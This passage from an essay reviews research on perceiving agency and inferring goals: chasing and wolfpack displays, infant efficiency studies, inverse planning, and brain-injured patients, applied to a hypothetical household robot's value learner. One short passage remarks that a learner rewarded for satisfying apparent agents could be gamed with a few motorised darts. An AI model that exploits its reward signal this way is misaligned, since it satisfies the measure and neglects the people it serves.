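In another of these experiments, people steered the sheep themselves and tried not to get caught. They did worst when the pursuit was moderately indirect. They could spot and escape a direct pursuer, and a very indirect one was bad at catching them.

### Shapes that point

The chasing experiments also showed that it matters which way the shapes face. In *The Wolfpack Effect*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) showed several arrowhead-shaped darts that moved at random but kept turning to point at a moving disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc together, though they weren't pursuing it.

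This is a clear over-attribution, because the program that moved the darts did not make them pursue anything. People also became worse at detecting an actual chase when the other shapes pointed at the disc. When they steered a disc themselves, they avoided regions where the darts pointed at it and preferred regions where the darts stayed at right angles to it.

The right-angled darts are an important control because they turn just as much and their orientation depends just as closely on the disc's position. People therefore can't be reacting only to the connection between the darts and the disc. Van Buren and Scholl, in *Animacy & Memory*, used similar controls in a card-matching game. Each card hid a disc and five darts, which pointed either at the disc or 45, 90 or 135 degrees away from it. People remembered the cards' locations better when the darts pointed at the disc.

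### Seeing an agent or deciding there is one

Heider and Simmel's experiment can't show whether people who wrote that the triangle was angry saw it as angry, or saw a triangle and thought up a story. Heider and Simmel used "perception" for every cognitive process that follows a stimulus, and their evidence consists of what people wrote afterwards, with no time limit.

The impression is more likely to be automatic if it affects people's behaviour even when that makes them do worse at a task. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, had people collect dots of food with a cursor while darts moved around the screen. The darts had nothing to do with the task, but people collected food less well when the darts turned to face the cursor. People who were only humouring the experimenter would have had no reason to do worse.

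Some of what people report about such displays is probably not automatic. Heider and Simmel's viewers, for example, could hardly have perceived an interest in renting out a house. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a fast search across the whole scene picks out movements that look goal-directed, and a slower, selective process infers the intention behind them. The slower process resembles inverse planning, which works backwards from actions to goals. This account fits the 1944 results, in which viewers agreed about who was fighting but disagreed about why.

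People labeling training data will still see darts on a screen as hunting even when they know the darts are not alive, so telling them the truth won't remove the impression, though it may change their answers. A value learner needs answers to "Does this want anything?", but participants in the experiments on dots mostly answered a different question, "Does this look alive?"

### Are people biased towards seeing agents?

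The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that evolution favoured people who were quick to see agents, because mistaking a boulder for a bear does little harm, while failing to recognise a real bear may be fatal. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that detects agents on slight evidence, and used this idea to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

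The cost argument is sound as far as it goes. Let p be the probability that the shape is a bear, M the cost of ignoring a bear and F the cost of running from a boulder. Running away is better when

p > F / (F + M).

If failing to run from a bear is 99 times as bad as running from a boulder, people should run whenever the probability of a bear is above 1%. Someone who runs at 2% can still believe, correctly, that the shape is almost certainly a boulder. So the argument supports acting cautiously, but doesn't require people to see bears that aren't there.

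A general readiness to see agents isn't needed to explain some everyday mistakes that seem to come from it. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010) observe that a car seems mindless while it responds predictably but seems to have a mind of its own once it starts stalling and lurching, and that people rely more on mental explanations when they are mentally busy. A mental state may simply be the easiest available explanation for something that moves unpredictably, and busy people use the easiest one.

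Direct tests have given the proposed device little support. If it exists to protect people from predators, fear should set it off. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, frightened people in a series of experiments and found little evidence that fear made them detect agents that weren't there. Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, asked people to look for beings in a virtual forest. Those who expected to meet one made many more false detections than those who didn't. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but by much less.

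The motion experiments support the same conclusion. People miss a disc that approaches them at 64% of its full speed, and a mere touch against a rectangle can stop them from seeing an agent. Neither would be expected of a system built to overreact to possible predators. People respond strongly to a few particular cues, such as facing and direct approach, so they see agents where only the cues are present and miss agents that don't display them. This doesn't rule out some overall bias, but a designer who assumed one and simply made the classifier stricter would miss more of the subtle agents and might well still count the darts as agents.

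### Too slow or too fast

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, 2007) found that people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed. In the first of four studies, 240 people between them rated 22 targets for speed and for mind by marking 115-millimetre lines. Humans averaged 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 32, vines 18, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6. People attributed less mind to targets whose speed was further from that of humans, and the average correlations in the three samples ranged from −0.44 to −0.63.

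That is weak evidence by itself, because people know other things about sunflowers. Restricting the analysis to animals helps. Their ratings were also highest at middling speeds, and brain weight didn't predict them. Changing the speed of the same target gives better evidence. In the second study, 63 students watched films of robots, action figures and an animation moving at a human pace, slowed to between 7% and 45% of that pace, or sped up to between 2.5 and 8 times it. They attributed the most consciousness, thought, intelligence and intention to the targets moving at a human pace.

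In the third study, forty-nine students watched pedestrians walk down a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at a normal speed of about 1.35 metres per second, at roughly half that speed, or at one and a half times that speed. They rated the pedestrians walking at normal speed highest on a score that combined competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind.

In the last study, a purple blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in all three films, but the people in the background moved at its pace, about three times as fast or a third as fast. The 94 viewers rated the blob as having the most mind when the people moved at its pace. Because its own movements never changed, this difference cannot be explained by their being too quick to follow or too slow to hold the viewers' attention. However, the result is the weakest of the four. The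 effect explained about 4% of the variation in ratings and was at the edge of statistical significance.

Preston herself later doubted part of the interpretation. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) found that people judge average-speed walkers more positively in general, and suggests that this may explain the earlier result, rather than a greater perception of mind. That seems a good explanation for the pedestrians, since three of the four items in their score were compliments, but it is less obvious why it would apply to a blob that eats cars.

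Speed also affects different judgements differently. Szego (2009), in *An Investigation into the Motion Cues Eliciting a Perception of Animacy*, found that people more often judge the faster of two objects to be alive, even when the difference in speed is an illusion. The two findings are compatible if speed makes a thing look alive but only a familiar pace makes it look thoughtful. The studies may also have used different ranges of speed, and a study without very fast objects can't test whether very high speed weakens either impression.

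The speed at which something is shown is a poor reason to change one's mind about whether it has preferences. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that plants could seem to want sunlight when shown in a time-lapse film. The plants respond to light in the same way whether the film is time-lapse or normal speed.

### What a classifier would copy

Suppose the designers of the household robot train its classifier on judgements like these. A security camera that swivels to follow the adult around the room would score highly because it always faces her. An elderly visitor who crosses the room at half the usual speed might score lower than her grandson, which would be a far more serious mistake. The classifier would have no evidence about the chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't move.

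People might be less likely to see a dog as an agent when it is on a lead. *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy* (van Buren, Gao and Scholl, 2016) starts from the observation that animate things are rarely attached to larger inanimate ones. When thin lines joined the discs in a chasing display, people became worse at detecting the chase, although the discs moved the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this with dogs, and a real dog offers many other cues that it is an agent. An unfamiliar machine in which only one part pursues a goal would offer fewer.

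Training on human judgements also makes the classifier easy to exploit. A learner that is rewarded for satisfying whatever looks like an agent might need only five darts and a motor to turn them, rather than convincing dolls.

More labels won't correct these errors, because the raters share them. It would help to have clips whose right answers are known independently, as in the chasing displays, where the program determines which disc pursues which. The designers could then measure how often their raters miss a subtle pursuer and correct for it. But this would correct only judgements about pursuit, and a disc programmed to pursue another has no obvious claim to have its wishes satisfied.

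### AI models watching triangles

A designer might replace the raters with an existing AI model, which has already learned a great deal from human descriptions, but the model would make different mistakes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models that take images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They used the Frith-Happé animations, which are silent clips of two triangles, each about 20 seconds long. In some clips one triangle tricks, mocks or coaxes the other, in some it only chases or follows, and in some both drift at random.

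The models described each clip in their own words, and three other language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the shapes. On the clips with tricking and coaxing, the nine models averaged 2.31, and all of them scored below the average of 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. Autistic adults in that study averaged 2.9. The models averaged 1.97 on the chasing clips and 0.92 on the random ones, so they distinguished purposeful motion from drifting, but they attributed much less intention to it than most people do.

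The models were at a disadvantage to the human viewers because they saw each clip as a grid of 16 still frames. Five of the nine models ranked the three kinds of clip in the expected order when the frames were numbered, and none did when they weren't. Human raters had scored the descriptions in the earlier study, but Zhang and colleagues used AI judges for the new ones and didn't check how well those judges agreed with people.

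They also played the clips backwards to four of the models. The average scores hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the models largely ignore the direction of time and may be matching patterns of motion. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers still saw persons when the film ran backwards, so a score for how much intention they attributed might not have changed much either. Their stories did change, including who hit whom. Comparing the models' stories in the two directions would better test whether the models had followed the action.

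## How infants and adults infer goals from efficient action

A dot that turns sharply can look alive even with nothing around it, but people also judge movements by their surroundings. Someone who climbs over a fence to reach a bus stop looks sensible, while someone who makes the same movements on open ground looks strange. Both judgements rest on the efficiency principle, the expectation that an agent will take the route to its goal that requires the least effort in the situation.

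The principle could help a value learner because it doesn't depend on faces, speech or a familiar pace. Infants seem to apply it before they can talk.

### The jump over nothing

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. An experimenter shows an infant one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which is called habituation. The experimenter then shows two new events, one that fits an expectation the infant might have and one that violates it. If infants look longer at the violation, the experimenter takes this as a sign that they had the expectation. In the studies reviewed in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a trial typically ended once the infant had looked away for two seconds.

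Infants also look longer at anything that looks new, which could produce the same result without any expectation about agents. Experimenters can control for this by making the expected event look newer to the infant than the unexpected one.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds a small circle jumping over a block to reach a large circle. Then the block disappeared. In one test event, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The straight path was new, but the infants looked longer at the old jump. Gergely later reported in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that the straight path attracted no renewed interest at all.

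In a control condition, the block stood behind the small circle, so the circle jumped although nothing was in its way. These infants then saw the same two test events and looked at them for about equally long. A general liking for jumps therefore can't explain the main result. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) reports that looking times for the two events differed by 0.52 standard deviations among the 30 infants in the main condition and by 0.10 among the 22 in the control.

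The infants in the main condition apparently worked out that the small circle was trying to reach the large one, and expected it to take a more efficient route once the block was gone. In the control condition, the jump was never an efficient way to reach the large circle, so the infants had no reason to expect anything in particular.

### Goals without minds

The title of the 1995 work refers to Dennett's intentional stance, but two of the researchers later argued for a simpler explanation. Gergely and Csibra's *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) proposes that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", which connects an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation. All three are states of the world, so an infant can connect them without any idea of beliefs or desires. The connection holds only if the action is the most efficient way to reach the goal within those constraints.

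If infants reason like this, they should be able to work out the goal, the constraints or the action from the other two. In the barrier study they knew the goal and the new constraints, and predicted the action. In a later study that Wik describes, a screen hid whatever the circle was jumping over, and 12-month-olds looked longer when the screen came away and there was no obstacle behind it. In another, a large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a gap too narrow for the large one. The large ball went round the gap, and both left the screen. Twelve-month-olds expected the large ball to catch the small one, but 9-month-olds showed neither this expectation nor the one about the hidden obstacle. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, repeated the chasing study with the same total amount of motion in both endings.

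Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, think that even adults usually predict what others will do without considering their mental states, and need to consider them mainly when somebody has a false belief. If they are right, an infant's surprise at the needless jump shows that the infant has represented a goal, but not that it thinks the circle wants anything. A value learner that copied the infant's reasoning could find goals, but would still have to decide which of them were preferences.

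### Hands, claws and boxes

The barrier study had only one possible target, so it couldn't show whether the infants thought the small circle was trying to reach the large circle or its location. In 1998, Amanda Woodward separated these possibilities by repeatedly showing infants a person reaching for one of two toys, then swapping the toys' positions. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence* (Woo, 2023) recounts that 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the original one. They had evidently taken the toy to be her goal.

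Woodward concluded that infants start with a narrow idea of which actions have goals and widen it with experience. Her evidence, reported in Kiraly (2003), was that infants of the same ages showed no sign of attributing a goal when a person touched the toy with the back of the hand, or when a mechanical claw grasped it. If she is right, an infant's sense of agency begins with familiar human actions, and efficiency matters less than the teleological theory claims.

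Csibra's *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) is evidence against this view. An earlier experiment had found that infants of this age attributed goals to a person and a humanoid robot but not to a moving box. When Csibra had the box go round an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the infants did attribute a goal to it. Each group contained only 12 infants, but *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* found that even 5-month-olds attribute goals to a box that moves by itself.

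Csibra concluded that variability is the most important behavioural cue to a goal. This makes sense because something that reaches the same place by different routes is less likely to be following a track than something that always swerves left. But a robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its turns at random also varies its route. Variation is evidence of a goal only if the routes keep ending in the same place and each one is efficient.

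### What a goal is worth

Knowing that a dog wants both its bowl and its ball doesn't tell a robot which to fetch. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) asked whether infants could work out such a preference from how much effort an agent was willing to make.

Their infants watched a cartoon character that could jump over walls to reach either of two others. For the square, it jumped a low wall but refused a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium wall but refused a high one. If the character acts only when the reward R is greater than the cost C, then

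C(low) < R(square) < C(medium) < R(triangle) < C(high).

The character therefore values the triangle more, although it approached and refused both targets equally often. The character then stood between the two on level ground, where both took the same effort to reach, and went to one of them.

Jumping a higher wall also means travelling further and faster, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and then trenches of different widths.

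| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the square | Looking time when it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Trenches | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The infants looked longer at the less valued choice in every experiment. No single experiment provides overwhelming evidence. For the ramps and trenches, Liu and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. But they had predicted the direction of both results beforehand, and the agreement across three different obstacles makes a simple visual explanation unlikely.

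This way of measuring value avoids the mistake in how Kosoy's g treats an adult's wish to keep breathing. Breathing takes her almost no effort, but the effort someone has made for a goal sets only a minimum on the goal's value. We could infer a maximum only if she had refused to make the effort needed to breathe, and she never has.

### Simpler explanations

Infants might understand efficiency only because they have reached for things themselves. Wik describes a test of this idea with 3.5-month-olds, who can't yet grasp objects. Some wore Velcro gloves that let them pick up a ball. Only these infants then looked longer when a person still reached in an arc after a barrier had been removed. A later study found the same expectation in untrained infants, but only when the person's hand was bare. Motor experience therefore seems helpful but not essential.

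In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida reanalysed individual responses from eight papers, covering 650 infants who couldn't yet reach. They hypothesise that success depends on how much a task requires an infant to represent, as well as on what the infant has done itself. No infant in the experiments with walls and trenches could jump over either, so experience of the particular action can't be necessary at ten months.

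Another, simpler possibility is that infants expect agents to have certain visible habits, such as moving along a flat surface while facing their goal (Liu and Spelke, 2017). One of Liu and Spelke's experiments, which Wik summarises, makes this less likely. Six-month-olds watched a character jump high for no reason. Then a low wall appeared in its path, and the character cleared it with either its usual high jump or a lower one. The infants looked longer at the high jump, but without the wall they looked about equally long at both. Both jumps left the ground, so an expectation of flat paths can't explain the difference.

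The infants who saw the circle jump needlessly in 1995 may have concluded only that they couldn't tell what it would do next, not that it wasn't an agent. Wik suggests that seeing an agent act inefficiently weakens the expectation that it will act efficiently, but doesn't remove it. That would be a sensible rule for a value learner too, because even a very inefficient creature may adjust what it does when the effort required changes.

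Critics also suspect that infants' looking times reflect only visual novelty. Kunin and colleagues tested this with 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old, covering expectations about both agents and physical objects. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 23% longer at visually new but expected events than at the last familiar one. If novelty caused both effects, the same factors should have influenced both. But infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty and no more strongly to unexpected events. This is good evidence that infants respond to something besides novelty, though it doesn't establish that they use a theory of agents.

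Looking times also measure infants' reactions after an event. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that they can give different results from predictive gaze, which measures where infants look before an action finishes. So an infant who is surprised by the needless jump may not have actively predicted the straight path beforehand.

### How reliable the infant results are

Wik combined 15 papers on efficiency, covering 1,020 infants. When the agent had first acted efficiently, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. When it had first acted inefficiently, the difference was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The original barrier study found the same pattern, but Wik also found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

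Kunin and colleagues found a smaller average of 0.29 for unexpected events of all kinds. One correction for missing studies reduced it to 0.17 and another to 0.23. Both figures are still clearly above zero, so the effect is probably real but small.

Wik's analysis found larger effects in older infants, while the analysis by Kunin and colleagues found smaller ones. The two analyses included different studies, and Wik's result for older infants depends considerably on two groups of 13 infants with effects of 1.5 and 2.7 standard deviations, so it would be unwise to rely on either trend.

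An average difference of this size can show that infants as a group expect efficiency, but not what one infant thinks of one circle. A designer who wanted to label training clips with infants' looking times would therefore need a great many infants for each clip.

### Inverse planning

Adults can report which goal they think an agent has, and how sure they are, so psychologists can compare their answers with a mathematical model. In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people infer goals by inverse planning. The observer imagines what an agent with each possible goal would do in the situation, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from what it did:

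P(goal | path, situation) ∝ P(path | goal, situation) · P(goal).

Suppose the robot watches an adult who wants to reach either the kitchen or the front door, and thinks both equally likely. At a fork, going left is two steps shorter if she wants the kitchen, and going right is two steps shorter if she wants the door. She usually takes the shorter way but sometimes errs, choosing each route with a probability proportional to e^(−β × steps), where β again stands for skill. With β = 1, her probability of taking the shorter way is

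e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88.

If she goes left, the odds in favour of the kitchen are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.4 to 1. If she goes left again at a similar fork, they rise to about 55 to 1.

Now suppose a locked gate blocked the right-hand path at both forks. She would have gone left whatever she wanted, so the odds stay even. The same movement can be strong evidence of a goal or no evidence at all, depending on what else she could have done. The infants in the barrier study were also sensitive to what else the agent could have done.

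Baker and colleagues tested the model by showing people a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The wall in the maze was solid in some clips and had a gap in others. Partway along the dot's path, people rated how likely each goal was. The predictions of the best version of the model, which let the agent change its goal, correlated at more than 0.9 with people's average ratings in the first experiment.

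That fit is impressive, but it concerns which goal an agent has. To find out whether the adult has a goal, the robot can add the possibility that she is wandering and picks a way at random each time. Two left turns have a probability of 0.25 if she is wandering, compared with 0.78 if she wants the kitchen. The turns therefore favour the kitchen over the door by 55 to 1, but over wandering by only about 3 to 1. A value learner that used inverse planning without this possibility could become very confident about what a system wanted with little reason to think that the system wanted anything.

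### Costs and rewards

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended inverse planning into what they call the naive utility calculus. They propose that people assume others choose whatever gives the highest utility, reward minus cost, and infer both parts from what they see. Liu and colleagues write it as

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) · P(R, C),

where A is the action, and they report that only a model with both rewards and costs fitted all their infant results and several earlier ones.

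A single choice usually doesn't separate how much a person wants something from how hard it is for them to get. If an elderly visitor doesn't climb the stairs to see the garden from the balcony, she may not care about the view, or she may care a great deal and find the stairs too painful. The reward minus the burden of the climb could be the same in both cases. If she takes a lift to the balcony as soon as somebody installs one, the stairs were stopping her. A robot that assumed stairs are equally hard for everyone would conclude that frail people want less than healthy ones.

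In one of Jara-Ettinger's studies, adults saw an astronaut cross different kinds of terrain, sometimes making a detour to collect a package. They estimated how tiring each terrain was and how much the astronaut wanted the package, and their estimates closely matched the model's. They could separate effort from desire because they saw several paths over the same terrain.

Infants know much less than adults about how much effort an action takes. Csibra and Gergely think that infants estimate effort by rough rules, such as the length of a path or the number of steps in an action, until they learn what bodies can do. These rules can produce strange expectations. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study in which 6- to 8-month-olds looked longer at a hand that moved objects out of the way unnecessarily than at an arm that bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm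 could. A household robot may have just as little information about what is hard for a dog.

### Comparing infants with machines

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns many of these experiments into short animations for testing both infants and machines. A model receives a series of episodes with the same agent, then two possible continuations. It passes if its prediction error is higher for the continuation that should be surprising.

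In 2023, Stojnić and colleagues gave the tasks to 11-month-olds and to neural networks trained on other animations of the same kind. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places, and to do so efficiently. The networks didn't reproduce this pattern.

Later models did better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported in 2022 that a Bayesian model with a built-in planner solved most of the benchmark almost perfectly. In 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues introduced a neural network without such a planner that beat earlier models on three of five groups of tasks. So the first networks' failure wasn't due to a general limit on learning from examples.

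Shu and colleagues' AGENT benchmark (2021) uses three-dimensional scenes to test reasoning about preferences, efficiency, hidden obstacles and the trade-off between effort and reward. For comparison, adults rated how surprising each scene was, and an inverse-planning model came close to their ratings. A neural network did well on the kinds of scene it had trained on but much worse on others, which is the weakness that matters most for a robot that will meet unfamiliar creatures.

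A value learner must first decide which systems have preferences. Neither benchmark tests this, because the moving figure in these scenes is always supposed to be an agent. The Bayesian models do so well partly because their designers gave them this assumption. A harder benchmark would include leaves, pendulums and vacuum cleaners, and would reward a model for attributing no goal to them.

### Infants, adults and the formal tests

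The barrier study tests a counterfactual, as causal tests do. Removing the block changes what the circle's actions would achieve, and the infants expect its behaviour to change accordingly. But by then they have already attributed a goal to it. If the circle keeps jumping, it fails the causal test, and the infants are surprised because they expected it to pass.

The infants must therefore have inferred the goal by watching. Wik notes that the height of the jump or the direction of the approach varied in the original displays, so the infants could see the action change with the situation before the experimenter removed anything. This is encouraging for a robot that has to rely on changes it doesn't make itself.

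Inverse planning scores each goal by how well it predicts the path, so it is closer to a compression test. If wandering is added as a possibility, the calculation for the adult in the corridor has much the same form as the comparison of mixtures by Orseau and colleagues. However, their observer also considers devices that follow fixed rules, while wandering is only the simplest way of not having a goal. An adult who follows a fixed rule of turning left at every fork would fool an observer who considered only goals and wandering.

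### Light and running water

Things without goals are often efficient too. For example, under Fermat's principle, a ray of light travelling between two points takes the fastest path, or at least one whose travel time barely changes if the path shifts slightly.

Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a pool, and a camera lies one metre below the surface and two metres away horizontally. Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water. If it enters the water x metres from the point below the lamp, the journey takes a time proportional to

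T(x) = √(1 + x²) + 1.33 √(1 + (2 − x)²).

A straight line would cross the surface at x = 1, which gives T = 3.30. The real ray crosses at about x = 1.27, where T is at its minimum of 3.26. Its path is about 2.6 centimetres longer than the straight line but takes 1% less time, because more of it is in air. If the pool were drained, the light would travel in a straight line.

This looks a lot like the circle that jumps only when there is a block. An observer who checked only whether the route was efficient and changed with the obstacles would conclude that light wants to reach the camera quickly.

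Moving the target shows how the dog differs from the light. A dog changes course when somebody moves its bowl, but no ray turns to follow a camera that has been moved. The camera picks up other light that the lamp was already sending out. The quickest path to the camera is also the quickest path to each point along the way, so nothing about the ray marks the camera as its destination. Woodward's experiment with the swapped toys is useful because it also moves the target. The formal tests give the right answer for light too, since the law of refraction is a very short mechanism, and light would bend in the same way if reaching the camera had no further effects.

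Water running downhill follows the local slope. This takes it round rocks, which can look purposeful, but the water will also collect in a hollow even if there is much lower ground just beyond the rim. In 1890, William James drew a similar contrast between iron filings, which press against a card that separates them from a magnet, and Romeo, who soon finds a way round or over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

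A robot could therefore require evidence that a system will move away from its goal to reach it. This requirement excludes the stream and the filings. Unfortunately, it also excludes a fly that keeps buzzing against a windowpane beside an open door, and perhaps an infant who can't yet crawl backwards.

### Clumsy, mistaken and playful people

Poor execution quickly weakens the evidence of a goal. Suppose an infant, who may want to reach the kitchen just as much as the adult does, crawls towards it through the same forks, but with β = 0.1 instead of 1. The infant takes the shorter way only 55% of the time. The robot would have to watch about 200 forks, on average, to reach the odds of 55 to 1 that two turns by the adult could provide.

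Failure is less of an obstacle to inferring a goal if the attempt is efficient. In an experiment that Wik describes, a person reached over a barrier for a ball and either got it or fell short. Infants of 10 and 12 months expected a direct reach once the barrier was gone, whether the person had succeeded or failed. Eight-month-olds did so only if they had seen the person succeed.

Mistaken beliefs need a different correction. If an adult walks past one café, looks round the corner and comes back to the first, her route is an inefficient way to reach any café on the street. It makes sense if she hoped to find a better one round the corner. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed in 2017 that people make this kind of inference with food trucks, and they modelled it by inferring beliefs and desires together. By doing the same, the robot can learn that she prefers a café she never reached.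 But each false belief it attributes to her has to count against the explanation, as each change of goal did in the gridworld.

Some actions are inefficient on purpose. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that people everywhere watch dances and rituals, whose movements are poor ways of reaching any outside goal. They found that adults tend to see such movements as the goal themselves. This is correct for a dancer, but similar reasoning could give a twitching creature a utility function that rewards its twitches. The robot needs independent evidence that the movements are deliberate, such as the dancer practising them and starting again after a mistake.

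People who work together can also look inefficient when each is judged alone. One parent may walk to the far side of the room to collect a bottle so that the other, who is holding the infant, doesn't have to get up. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* reports that 14-month-olds consider both partners' total effort, though the results for younger infants were inconclusive. A robot that scored each parent separately would rate the first parent's route as wasteful, and might try to save that parent the walk by sending the other.

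## What the tests say about the same hard cases

We can apply a compression test and a causal test to the same nine cases and compare the verdicts with what people think. Researchers have stated some of these verdicts. The others, marked with a dagger, are inferred from how a test works, from earlier experiments or from common knowledge.

| Case | Compression test | Causal test | People |
|---|---|---|---|
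| Falling stone | No: Newton's laws describe it better | No†: it would fall whatever falling achieved | No: rocks got 6 out of 115 for mind |
| Rock blocking a pipe | Can pass by accident | No: it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe | No†: it doesn't move |
| Thermostat | Borderline: its rule and its goal are about equally short | Not by itself, but yes together with its designers | No†: it barely moves |
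| Bottle cap | No: "rigid object" is simpler than any goal | No†: it would stay put even if that let the water out | No†: it doesn't move |
| Patient who responds only in brain recordings | No†: "does nothing" is a very short rule | No†, if only movement counts | No: doctors see no response to commands |
| Seedling | No†, for bending towards light | Probably no†: it bends even if that brings less energy | Barely: sunflowers got 11 out of 115 for mind |
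| Firm | Yes†: profit predicts many different decisions | Yes: it would change its price if customers changed | Yes†: people talk about what companies want |
| Ant colony | Borderline†: the ants' rule is about as short as the goal | Mixed†: some colonies stick to an outdated trail | Unclear†: people see ants more easily than a colony |
| Language model at work on a task | Yes†: the request is far shorter than the mechanism | Varies†: some models adapt to changed tools, others don't | Divided: about one US adult in five thought sentient AI already existed |

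All three columns give the same answer for the stone and the bottle cap, which hardly anybody worries about. They also all give the same wrong answer for the patient.

### Patients who respond only in a brain scanner

In 2006, Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks, although she showed no outward response.

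Her case is not rare. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) combined data on 353 adults with brain injuries from six centres. Staff tested each patient at the bedside and with functional MRI (which tracks blood flow in the brain), EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity) or both. Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them during functional MRI or EEG. About half of the 60 showed other signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. The rest were diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state, which doctors regard as unconscious.

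The recordings also miss many people who can follow commands. Of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded in the recordings. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the recorded tasks are harder, since a patient has to keep them up for minutes, and that the analysis is so strict about avoiding false positives that it produces false negatives. If the recordings missed the same share of the outwardly unresponsive patients who could follow commands, about 65% of the unresponsive group could do so. This is an extrapolation, and the rate of hidden responses varied from 2% to 45% between centres, but 25% is probably too low for this group.

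If only movement counts as output, a compression test has no data on a patient who cannot move, and no change to her surroundings will make her move. Counting brain activity as output gives both tests data. Even then, a compression test may not favour describing her as having a goal, because "activate the motor regions on hearing 'tennis'" is hardly longer than "wants to do as asked". Doctors are convinced because they already know from elsewhere that the task takes language, memory and attention, and that healthy people produce the same activity when they follow the instruction.

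A causal test could do better. An experimenter might let the patient answer questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking for "no", and later swap their meanings. If the patient changed what she imagined to match, she would be choosing it for its effect.

The household robot has no scanner, so it should treat a motionless person as untested rather than as having failed. It should also take into account that she is human and that nearly all humans want things, which none of the tests uses as evidence.

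### Plants

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light because the shaded side of its stem grows faster. This mechanism takes about as few words to state as the goal of reaching the light, so a compression test has no reason to prefer the goal. But bending is only one of the things a plant does. It also sends roots downwards, closes the pores in its leaves when it is short of water, and may flower only when the days reach a certain length. Each response has its own mechanism, so the list of mechanisms grows, while "survive and set seed" remains short. An observer who studied the whole plant might therefore reach a different verdict from one who studied only the stem. (The goal isn't as cheap as it looks, though, because predicting a plant's behaviour from it takes a lot of biology.)

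The result also depends on how often the observer looks. One reading a second gives 86,400 readings a day, and the observer can predict nearly all of them by assuming that the plant stays as it was. With one reading a day, the plant's turning becomes visible. An observer who chooses a time step suited to animals can therefore introduce the same bias that makes people attribute less mind to slow things, even though the formulas don't favour fast systems.

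Causal tests require patience for the same reason. If a mouse needs 20 one-minute runs to learn that the cheese has moved, the experimenter waits 20 minutes. If a plant needed 20 three-day rounds of growth, the experimenter would have to wait two months, and anyone who stopped after a week would record a failure.

An experiment could separate a seedling's bending from its usual benefit. Stems bend mainly towards blue light, but leaves can also get energy from red light. A seedling with a dim blue lamp on its left and a bright red one on its right should bend left, where it has less to gain. If it never stopped bending left, it would fail the causal test, and its bending would be like the thermostat's switching. Evolution shaped the response because of its effects, but the plant can't adjust it when those effects change.

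Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe each system by a profile of seven capacities instead of giving a yes or no. These include detecting features of the surroundings, having goals, planning, learning from surprises and acting without outside control. One of their examples is a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a suitable place to settle. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind. A grain of sand in the current isn't an agent, even if it happens to move in a similar way.

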